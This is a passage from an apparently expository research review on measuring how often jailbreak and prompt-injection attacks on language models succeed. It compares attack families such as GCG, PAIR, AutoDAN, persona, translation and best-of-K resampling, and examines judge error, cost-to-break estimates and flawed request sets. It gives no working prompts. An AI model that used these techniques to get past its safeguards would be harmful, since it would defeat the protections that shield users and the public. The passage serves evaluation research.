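Adaptive attacks still succeed more often than static ones against more recent models, though both success rates are much lower. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked models from Anthropic with 7,826 harmful requests and had the same five AI judges check every apparent success. Static disguises, such as encoding the request, worked in 0.17% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. An adaptive search that branched from its most promising attempts succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests,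 respectively.

Those percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat, because Franco tried six static disguises on each request and counted every try separately. The static attacks produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8. Even if every answer came from a different request, that would be about 1% of requests, far below 8.5%.

### People and automated search

The contest showed that the automated attacks had missed some weaknesses too. The contestants and the search program both attacked 29 combinations of defense, model and task. The program succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one contestant succeeded in every one.

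The comparison is uneven, as Nasr and colleagues point out, because many people worked on each scenario while the program ran only once, and its results vary a lot from run to run. Comparing the program with individuals is fairer, but only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly ahead of the program, and the other two did worse than it did. So a typical contestant was not better than the program, but a large and varied group found weaknesses that one run missed.

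### Objections to the retest

Nasr and colleagues examined each defense before choosing the attack they thought most likely to beat it. This is legitimate because they wanted to show that a working attack exists, and one is enough, although choosing the method after seeing the target would be a serious flaw in most experiments. A real attacker would also pick the most promising method. But the choice makes the attack success rates unsuitable for ranking the defenses, and the team warns that its numbers are not necessarily comparable. A defense with a rate of 71% may be stronger than one with 95%, or it may have faced a less suitable attack. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, makes the same point about the improvements that defense papers report, which come from different attacks, models, judges and budgets.

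The selection of defenses also limits the conclusion. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads untrusted material. Planted text then can't change which tools the agent uses, so the attack would have been bound to fail in most test cases. They add that such defenses suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Still, the results apply to defenses that rely on a model to recognize or ignore an attack, and are not evidence against designs that restrict what a hijacked agent could do.

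As with Meta-SecAlign, the new rates do not show that the original ones were wrong. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes its adaptive retests as harder than the tests the defenses originally faced, and "not a correction of the original papers".

Even a strong attack does not fix every problem with a test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers kept the attack, the prompts, the defense and the judge the same, and varied only some of the text the defense could read during scoring. Depending on that text, the defense had a statistically significant benefit in either three of four comparisons or none, and a stronger attack would not have revealed this difference.

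The most practical objection is that real attackers have limited means. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power, and say they did not study how hard each defense is to break. They defend this as standard in computer security, where a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors does not count as secure. A company deciding whether to release a product may see it differently. A defense achieves much of its purpose if breaking the system takes more money or skill than nearly all attackers have.

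The attacks on the AgentDojo defenses needed far fewer than the 800 queries allowed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defense and between 14 and 46 with a defense. On GPT-5 Mini, MELON raised the median from 58 to 110. In these cases, the defenses increased the median number of queries by at most a factor of about four.

Access to information may have been a bigger advantage than computing power. The search program received the system's response to each attempt and, when it attacked a filter, the filter's confidence score too. Someone who plants text in a web page usually can't see how strangers' agents respond to it, although they could practice on their own copy of a public product.

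### Cost to break as a measure

Testers can account for attackers' resources by measuring how much an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, did this in July 2026 for the flagship models of four companies. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons or hacking. It found them for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either in the same way, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

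The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), describes how the researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per field. They tried the attacks that worked on at least half of those requests on a set of 24, and those that passed that round on all 72.

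Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal in at least one field against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the researchers spent $58 for each universal attack they found against Grok 4.5 and $278 for each one against Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, they could only calculate a lower limit on the cost. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in that pool would work, so an attacker should expect to try hundreds before finding one.

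Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate for an attacker who needs just one universal jailbreak and wants to be sure that it is reliable. Leaving out a correction for attacks that are near-copies of each other, it comes down to

cost ≈ price per query × queries per attack tested × attacks tested before one works

By this measure, Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 to break, depending on the field, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between $307 and $581. The exception is biology, where none of the random attacks was universal against any of the four models. The "under $300" figure therefore depends on how the cost is calculated, but the order of the models stayed the same under every variation the researchers tried.

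The comparison between models is also fairly sound, because all four faced the same attacks, requests and judges. The one notable difference in settings was that the researchers let Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reason less than the other two in the first round. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this should have disadvantaged the two models that held up.

Given these results, the objection about limited means largely fails, at least for two of the four models. An attacker with a few hundred dollars and suitable software could have broken them without adapting the attack to either model. The dollar figures cover only what the attacker pays for the model's answers, not the cost of building the software or the risk that the provider notices the attempts and closes the account. They also depend on the provider's prices, so breaking a more expensive model costs more,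 even if its safeguards are no better.

Skill has an even larger effect on the effort an attack takes. Of the 500 attacks that the experienced tester designed, 385 (77%) were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random attacks. None of the 500 was universal against the other two models.

However, holding out in this test is a weaker result than surviving the kind of attack that Nasr and colleagues used. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The $14,000 is a lower limit for only one kind of search, and an adaptive attacker might pay less.

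Claude Fable 5 resisted all 1,500 attacks in FAR.AI's test, but Franco's adaptive search got 393 harmful answers out of it. The results are compatible because the two teams measured different things. FAR.AI looked for a single method that would work on most requests in a highly dangerous field. Franco counted individual requests for which the search found any wording that worked, across ten categories that included misinformation and copyright. The search succeeded on about 5% of those requests.

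## The same answers scored by different judges

The retests described so far changed the attack, but a change of judge can move an attack success rate just as far. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight published jailbreak methods on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with 50 requests from AdvBench. This gave 150 cases for each attack. They scored the answers in three ways:

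- Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list.
- A trained classifier, which learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, gives each answer a risk score. Anything above 0.5 counts as a success.
- A rubric judge, the language model Qwen3-30B, follows written instructions from an earlier benchmark called StrongREJECT. It checks whether the model refused and rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

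The table shows how many of the 150 cases each judge counted as successes.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| PAIR (a second model revises the request after each attempt) | 137 | 69 | 31 |
| Rewriting (the target model rephrases the request) | 132 | 23 | 34 |
| GCG (an added string of characters) | 99 | 32 | 40 |
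| DeepInception (a science-fiction story with several layers) | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| AutoDAN (a search that combines and mutates prompts) | 95 | 10 | 55 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 93 | 10 | 79 |
| In-context attack (examples of harmful answers) | 21 | 2 | 23 |

The translation attack translates each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, languages in which models have seen little text, and translates the answers back into English. It was the most successful of the eight attacks according to keyword matching and the classifier, and the least successful according to the rubric judge. The researchers read a sample of 50 answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. For example, when asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, the model returned a sentence about such a letter. Keyword matching counts an answer like this as a success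 because it contains no refusal, even though it doesn't help an attacker.

*TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, deals with this problem by adding a third label. Its judge can mark an answer "deflected" if the model neither refused nor did what the request asked, often because it didn't seem to understand. A judge with only two labels has to count such answers as either successful attacks or evidence that the safeguards worked.

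The rubric judge was sometimes more lenient than the others. It counted 56 successes for DeepInception, while the classifier counted none. Even keyword matching could be stricter than the rubric judge. It counted 46 of Vicuna's 50 answers to the persuasion attack as successes, while the rubric judge counted all 50. An answer that gives the requested help can still fail keyword matching if it includes a phrase from the refusal list.

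These counts can't show which judge is right because the researchers had no human labels for comparison. The judges also didn't always score the same text. When an attack produced several answers to a request, keyword matching counted a success if any of them passed, while a separate program chose one answer for the classifier. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search, so it was partly judging its own work. Chao and colleagues don't allow JailbreakBench's judge to be used to develop attacks or defenses submitted to the benchmark. For the translation attack, at least, reading the answers shows that most of the successes reported by keyword matching were not real.

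The gap of 93 percentage points for that attack is about as large as the gaps between attack and defense papers. But differences between judges can't explain the conflicting results on AgentDojo, because AgentDojo uses a program to check whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

### The StrongREJECT rubric

The rubric comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which observed that most jailbreak papers claimed success rates near 100%. One earlier paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and showed the start of an answer that looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, most of the answers were empty or incoherent, and the full answers contained no usable information about explosives.

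Their rubric therefore measures how useful an answer would be to an attacker:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't. The judge rates the other two qualities from 1 to 5, and the benchmark converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. An answer rated 3 for being specific and 4 for being convincing gets 0.5 and 0.75, which average to a score of 0.625. A refusal always scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both qualities.

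To test the rubric, the researchers had five people rate 1,361 answers for how fully the model had been jailbroken. Compared with their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overestimated success by 0.48 on average, and a commonly used GPT-4 judge by 0.21. The rubric and the HarmBench classifier were each off by about 0.01. OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks for harmful language, underestimated success by 0.16.

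Most of the 37 jailbreaks that the researchers then tested scored far below the rates in the papers that introduced them. One reason is that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. The researchers applied the same jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model with no safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at getting other models to comply tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. A judge that only checks for refusals misses this loss of quality.

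The inflated claims were about individual jailbreaks, and the models were still unsafe. A few of the jailbreaks worked well, and an attacker who used the best of the 37 for each request would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model.

### A checklist for each request

*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) went further, with a separate checklist for each request. The researchers had reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that most relied on keywords to score answers, or on a general language model with no criteria specific to the request. Each checklist names the things and steps an answer would have to include to help an attacker, 4.3 on average, and the judge only has to check whether each one is there. When three different models did the judging, their scores varied at least 76% less than with earlier rubrics.

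They then collected answers that had failed in recognizable ways and checked how often each judge counted them as successes. These were the results for two types of failure:

| Judge | Answer only rephrases the request | Answer misunderstands the request |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching (no refusal phrase) | 88% | 73% |
| HarmBench classifier | 64% | 22% |
| StrongREJECT | 17% | 39% |
| GuidedBench checklist | 5% | 7% |

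The first column covers the kind of answer that the translation attack often produced. The cases are deliberately difficult, so the error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary answers. A language model picked out the failed answers, and the researchers acknowledge that a few of them contained some harmful information.

Papers had reported success rates above 90% for some of the attacks, but the highest-scoring one on GuidedBench, AutoDAN, averaged about 30%. Part of the difference arises because GuidedBench reports the average share of checklist points that the answers contain, not the share of requests for which the attack succeeds. AutoDAN's 30% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of its attempts failed. If every answer contained one point out of three, GuidedBench would report 33%, while a yes-or-no judge might count every answer as a success.

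The choice of judge had less effect on how the attacks ranked. The four judges that used language models ranked the attacks in broadly the same order, but one of the keyword methods almost reversed the ranking of attacks that don't need access to the model's internals.

### How often judges are wrong

Researchers can count a judge's mistakes by comparing its verdicts with human labels. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes. Precision is the share of attacks marked as successes that actually succeeded.

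*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on 596 answers that people had labeled for HarmBench. The HarmBench classifier flagged 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Most of what the other three judges, all small general-purpose models, flagged was harmful, but they flagged only 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful answers.

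Gao's figures imply that 270 of the answers, or 45%, were harmful. The success rate would have been 53% if scored by the classifier, and 36%, 8% and 3% if scored by the other three judges. The comparison favors the classifier, because HarmBench's developers had collected these answers to validate it. Gao also gave the general-purpose models a short, untuned instruction, and larger models might do better.

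Judges often do best in tests run by their own developers. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that its judge was 97.27% accurate on a new set of 330 answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) later tested six judges on the same answers, and a competitor, JADES, came first with 95.2% accuracy. Mu used the same language model for every judge that needed one, so JailMeter wasn't running in its original form. StrongREJECT came second on both of Mu's test sets, with 89.5% and 93.0%.

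*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. Using 6,642 human labels, it found that four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, did only slightly better than chance on average. Accuracy varied with the attack, the model under attack and the topic of the request. When requests were undisguised, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's.

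*A Coin Flip for Safety* probably disagrees with Mu mainly because of the answers it used. It labeled only answers that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, and for the main comparison it balanced the sample so that half really were harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Mu's larger set includes refusals, although the judges also did well on the set of 330, which doesn't. Accuracy near 50% on such a sample therefore means that a judge adds little on the answers where a second opinion would be most useful, not that it gets half of all answers wrong.

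Using several judges doesn't solve the problem. For some requests, the four judges in that study agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong.

Human labels have limits too. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers independently labeled the same 40 answers. Their reliability, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two narrower judgments behind it. Labels also depend on what counts as harmful. The labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count an answer as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work, as long as the model was trying to comply, whereas StrongREJECT gives little credit for an answer that isn't specific or convincing.

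### How judge errors change the reported rate

A simple formula shows how a judge's mistakes affect an attack success rate. Let α be the true success rate. Out of all answers, a share α are real successes, and the judge recognizes a fraction TPR of them. The remaining share, 1 − α, are failures, and the judge wrongly counts a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two groups gives

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

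Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the reported rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply the following error rates:

- For one system, TPR is 0.90 and FPR is 0.30, so the expected rate is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60.
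- For the other, TPR is 0.76 and FPR is 0.16, so the expected rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46.

The judge makes the same number of mistakes on both systems, but more of them are false positives for the first system and more are missed successes for the second. Using the same judge for two systems, or knowing its overall accuracy, is therefore not enough to make their success rates comparable.

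Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack paper that used two judges. The attack's success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT. Readers would draw opposite conclusions about which model was safer, depending on the judge. The same paper notes that both types of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for a harmful answer.

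False positives distort the measured success rate most when few attacks succeed. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares two judges with human labels on 100 answers to AdvBench requests. Keyword matching had a false positive rate of 53.2%, compared with 4.8% for a GPT-4 judge, and both missed 13.2% of the real successes. If a defense cut the true success rate from 50% to 10%, the measured rate would fall from 46% to 13% with the GPT-4 judge, but only from 70% to 57% with keyword matching. If the defense stopped every attack, keyword matching would still give a success rate of 53%.

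Judges can also differ by a large factor when both report low rates. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges scored the same 12 million answers from a small model. One labeled 0.3% of them unsafe and the other labeled 4.4%, almost 15 times as many.

When a judge misses successful attacks, even an attack that always works will tend to score below 100%. Timm and colleagues checked the judges they used for FAR.AI's security leaderboard against 600 human labels. The judges had a false positive rate of only 2.3%, but they missed 23.6% of the real successes, and 33% in biology. If they missed successes at the same rate in the leaderboard tests, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% that FAR.AI requires of a universal jailbreak. This may partly explain why none of the randomly assembled attacks counted as universal in biology.

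The formula also shows which mistake to look for. A reported rate near 100% can be too high only if the judge counted failed attacks as successes, and a rate near 0% can be too low only if the judge missed real successes. The most useful answers to check are therefore those marked as successes in an attack paper and those marked as failures in a defense paper.

### Correcting a reported rate

Solving the formula for α gives an estimate of the true success rate:

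α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems in the example above, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the apparent difference disappears.

Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, 53% × 0.835 is about 44%, close to the true 45%. But this correction only removes false positives and doesn't add back missed successes. The general-purpose model that recognized 17% of the harmful answers would have given a rate of 8%, and multiplying by its precision of 0.94 moves that slightly further from the true 45%.

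Precision also depends on how many attacks succeed, so a figure from one experiment may not apply to another. In Gao's data, the classifier's false positive rate works out at about 16%. If only 5% of answers were harmful, a judge with the same TPR and FPR would flag about 20% of them, and three quarters of the flagged answers would be harmless. Multiplying that 20% by the old precision of 0.835 would give 17%, more than three times the true rate. The full formula would give the correct 5%, provided the error rates were the same.

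A judge's error rates often differ from one study to another. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, the keyword judge counted 86.8% of successful attacks as successes, but also 53.2% of failed ones. Correcting the 96% success rate that Nguyen and colleagues reported for the translation attack with these rates gives (0.96 − 0.532) / (0.868 − 0.532), or about 127%, which is impossible. The two teams may have used different lists of refusal phrases, and keyword matching has much more trouble with answers that only repeat a translated request than with ordinary refusals. The impossible result exposes the problem here, but a wrong correction will often produce a plausible number.

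The correction also becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because a small error in either is divided by a small number. If they are equal, the judge flags real successes and failures equally often, and its verdicts contain no information about α. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are roughly in this situation on the hardest answers.

Small validation samples also leave a judge's error rate uncertain. The GPT-4 judge's false positive rate of 4.8% comes from 3 mistakes on 62 harmless answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. If a defense paper used this judge and reported an attack success rate of 5%, readers couldn't tell from that figure whether any of the attacks had worked.

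The formula also assumes one answer per request, but judge errors add up when an attack gets many attempts. If two judges define success differently, a correction can't reconcile their scores until someone chooses a definition.

### Requests that are not harmful

Even a perfect judge of whether a model did what it was asked can't fix a test whose requests are harmless. For example, Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for "political activities" requests, and presented this as striking because OpenAI explicitly prohibits such activities. When Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the requests, nearly all of them were borderline or harmless.

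Many of the requests are questions about whether the model can do a task, and they leave out details it would need to do it. One is about writing policy proposals for a political candidate, but it names neither the candidate nor the policies. Llama 3 replied with a request for more information, which breaks no rule. Another is for campaign materials for different demographic groups, but it doesn't mention that the campaign is political, and the model responded as if it were about marketing. The model answered other requests with general advice that would be of little use to anyone without experience in campaigning or programming.

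Souly and colleagues found similar faults in other test sets. One request in MaliciousInstruct is about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answered it. Another set includes a request for classified nuclear weapons information, which a model presumably doesn't have. About 5% of AdvBench's requests are for bomb-making instructions, so this one topic strongly influences the total.

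These faults can push a rate in either direction. If 20 of 100 requests are harmless and the model answers all of them, an attack that succeeds on 5% of the other 80 will have a reported rate of 24%. A request that no model could answer lowers the rate if the judge checks for useful information, but an invented answer to it counts as a success if the judge checks only for refusals.

Huang and colleagues started with 1,823 requests from six existing sets and kept only 200, most of which they rewrote. They required that models refuse each request when asked directly, that it have a clear answer, and that the answer not serve an innocent purpose just as well. Souly and colleagues applied similar rules to the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, and also chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes the answers easy to check and safe to publish, but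 it also means that a high score on StrongREJECT shows only that the model's safeguards failed, not that the attacker learned anything hard to find.

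## One attempt or hundreds: how counting changes the result

Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request 99% of the time. A defense paper can report that the model blocks 99% of attempts. If an attack paper allows 392 attempts and counts a success when any of them works, the attack has about a 98% chance of succeeding. Both results are correct for the same model, request and judge.

If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K. Therefore

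chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt. A benchmark's best-of-K rate is the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds, averaged over all its requests.

### A comparison between 392 answers and one

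The number 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023) introduced a method that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies only the settings that control how the model picks its words. The most important setting is temperature, which sets how random the choice is. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the paper reported success rates of 89% for this method and 31% for GCG's string search.

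For the new method, the researchers tried 49 combinations of settings and collected 8 answers with each, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking answer, and the judge assessed that one. GCG ran for 500 steps on each request, but the judge assessed only one answer, produced with the final string. If each attempt at a request had a 1% chance of success, the new method would nearly always be counted as succeeding on that request, and GCG almost never would. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG the best of 392 answers, using the strings it tried during those steps.

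They then reran the experiment with 49 answers per request for every combination of settings, so they could calculate the single-attempt rate and the best-of-49 rate from the same answers. On the 13B model, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. The high success rate therefore came mainly from combining random settings with many attempts. On the smaller 7B model, the single-attempt rate also rose with temperature, so the settings alone had some effect there.

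### Why the average is not enough

A best-of-49 rate can rise while the single-attempt rate stays the same, because the single-attempt rate is an average and doesn't show how the successes are spread across requests. The table shows four imaginary models, all with a single-attempt rate of 20%.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
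| 20% on every request | 20% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% on half the requests, 0% on the rest | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 96% on a fifth of the requests, 1% on the rest | 20% | 28% | 52% | 98% |
| 100% on a fifth of the requests, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last two models are almost impossible to tell apart with one attempt per request, but an attacker who makes many attempts could succeed on nearly every request with one and only a fifth of requests with the other. For a given average success rate, the best-of-K rate is highest when every request has the same chance of success, so putting the average into the formula gives an upper limit rather than an estimate.

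In the rerun, higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but gave others a small chance of success where they'd had almost none. These changes roughly canceled out in the average, but the best-of-49 rate rose because a small chance on each attempt adds up over 49 attempts.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect in repeated attacks on leading models. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of that chance over all requests falls much more slowly, because some requests are very unlikely to succeed on any given attempt.

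This makes it hard to predict what a larger number of attempts would achieve. The simple approach is to measure a success rate for each request and put it into the formula, but a request that fails 100 times out of 100 then gets a chance of zero forever. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this approach to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts from the first 100, and were off by 12 percentage points on average. Their own method assumes that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1, and was off by less than 2 points. It predicts

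ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from fitting the curve to the results so far. If an attack has succeeded on 70% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is about 85%. Such predictions depend on the assumed curve, and *Escaping Alignment* found that success rates didn't follow a clean curve of this kind.

### Plain requests as a control

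Researchers can check how much of an attack's success comes from repetition by running a negative control, a test that leaves out the thing under study. They send the original request without any jailbreak, using the same number of attempts as the attack. Only success beyond the control's can be credited to the jailbreak.

Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on 160 requests. Each jailbreak had about 50 attempts per request, while the plain requests, sent without a jailbreak, had one attempt each and succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 attempts each at a high temperature, the success rate rose to 83%. The best jailbreak had a reported rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

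The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Some requests were also harmless, which makes the 83% a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. But most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage over plain requests disappeared once both had a similar number of attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar control with their 50 AdvBench requests on Llama 2 7B, at their software's default temperature. With one attempt, none of the plain requests succeeded according to any of their three judges. With 100 attempts, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the trained classifier and 50% by the rubric judge. An informal check by hand put it at about 42%.

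Part of the spread arises because a judge's mistakes accumulate over many attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. If it wrongly flags 4.8%, that chance rises to 99%. A judge that works well for single answers can therefore be useless for measuring a best-of-100 success rate.

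The manual check suggests that many of the successes were real, though. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. A high success rate in the control weakens the claim that the jailbreak is effective, but it also suggests that the model can give harmful answers without it.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, built this control into a comparison of 19 attacks. They gave plain requests the same number of attempts as each group of attacks, using the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and the HarmBench classifier as judge. These are the success rates for plain requests:

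| Model | 5 attempts | 15 attempts | 36 attempts | 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% |

Repeated attempts raised the success rate far less on the better-defended models. If every request to GPT-4o had the same chance of success on each attempt, a rate of 7% after 5 attempts would rise to 69% after 80. The actual rate was 11%, so the successes must have come from a small group of requests, while most of the others had little or no chance.

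Some attacks also did worse than the control, which used plain requests. On Vicuna, the four attacks that use a language model to write prompts succeeded on between 70% and 91% of requests, while plain requests reached 98% with the same 80 attempts. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, attacks that ask the model to play a persona had success rates of 0% or 1%, compared with 7% and 5% for plain requests. Luo and Han suggest that developers have trained newer models to resist these well-known personas.

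Repeated attempts don't fully explain the success of other attacks. With 36 attempts, SeqBreak, which disguises the request with a template, succeeded on 98% of requests on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests with the same number of attempts reached 8% and 6%.

The three controls gave very different rates for Llama 2 models: 83% after 50 attempts, 50% after 100 as scored by the rubric judge, and 9% after 80. The teams used different requests, judges and temperatures, so a control from one paper can't replace one missing from another. For Meta-SecAlign, repeating AgentDojo's ready-made attack as many times as the adaptive search could try would show how much of the rise from 2% to 96% retries alone could explain.

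### More attempts can change the ranking

In a separate experiment on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared two of their eight attacks, DeepInception and rewriting. At first, DeepInception had one answer per request, while rewriting ran five searches of up to five rounds of rephrasing each. Rewriting led 64% to 32%, according to the rubric judge. When the researchers gave DeepInception five answers and cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception led 66% to 16%.

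Both attacks could now produce at most five answers per request, but the comparison was still not entirely fair. Rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its attempts, and it needs extra model calls to rephrase requests and check for refusals. The experiment also covered only 50 requests, in a single run. It shows that the first ranking depended on the setup, but not that DeepInception is the better attack.

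Feng and colleagues found a simpler reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where only the number of attempts changed. With one attempt, a model trained to write strings that trigger harmful answers did better than random changes to a request's letters and capitalization. By the 15th attempt, the random changes were ahead. After 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained model on 75%. A paper that reported results only for one attempt, or only for 1,000, would give readers the wrong impression of which method does better at the other count.

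### How reliably a single prompt works

A best-of-K success shows that an attack worked at least once in K attempts, not that it will work again. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, repeated a jailbreak prompt that had already succeeded on the open model they were attacking. It worked in only 5 of 10 attempts, although the method that produced it had a published success rate of 80%.

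The two figures are compatible. The 80% is the share of requests for which the method found a working prompt, on a different, closed model. The 5 out of 10 is how often one such prompt worked when reused. A method could score 100% by finding a working prompt for every request, even if each prompt failed half the time when reused.

Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting a success only if all k evaluations label the answer harmful, unlike best-of-K, which requires only one. If each evaluation independently has a chance p of labeling the answer harmful, the chance that all of them do is p^k. With p = 0.5 and k = 10, this is about 0.1%, compared with 99.9% under a best-of-10 rule.

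When the researchers required ten harmful verdicts instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. But the drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, which made it always give the same verdict on the same answer. So the drop came from the judge's randomness and is weak evidence about whether the attacks were reliable. The researchers also note that one of their evaluation sets had only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict moved the rate by 10 points.

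Setting the target model's temperature to zero doesn't always remove the randomness either. Monteuuis and colleagues sent ordinary questions to two Anthropic models ten times each at that setting. Repeated answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Which count suits which attacker

Best-of-K is the right measure for an attacker who can retry with little effort, recognize a success and stop there. Feng and colleagues argue that it reflects real risk better than a single attempt because attackers can automate thousands of tries. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes a similar case for agents in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). CAISI staff tried five hijacking tasks on an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with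 25.

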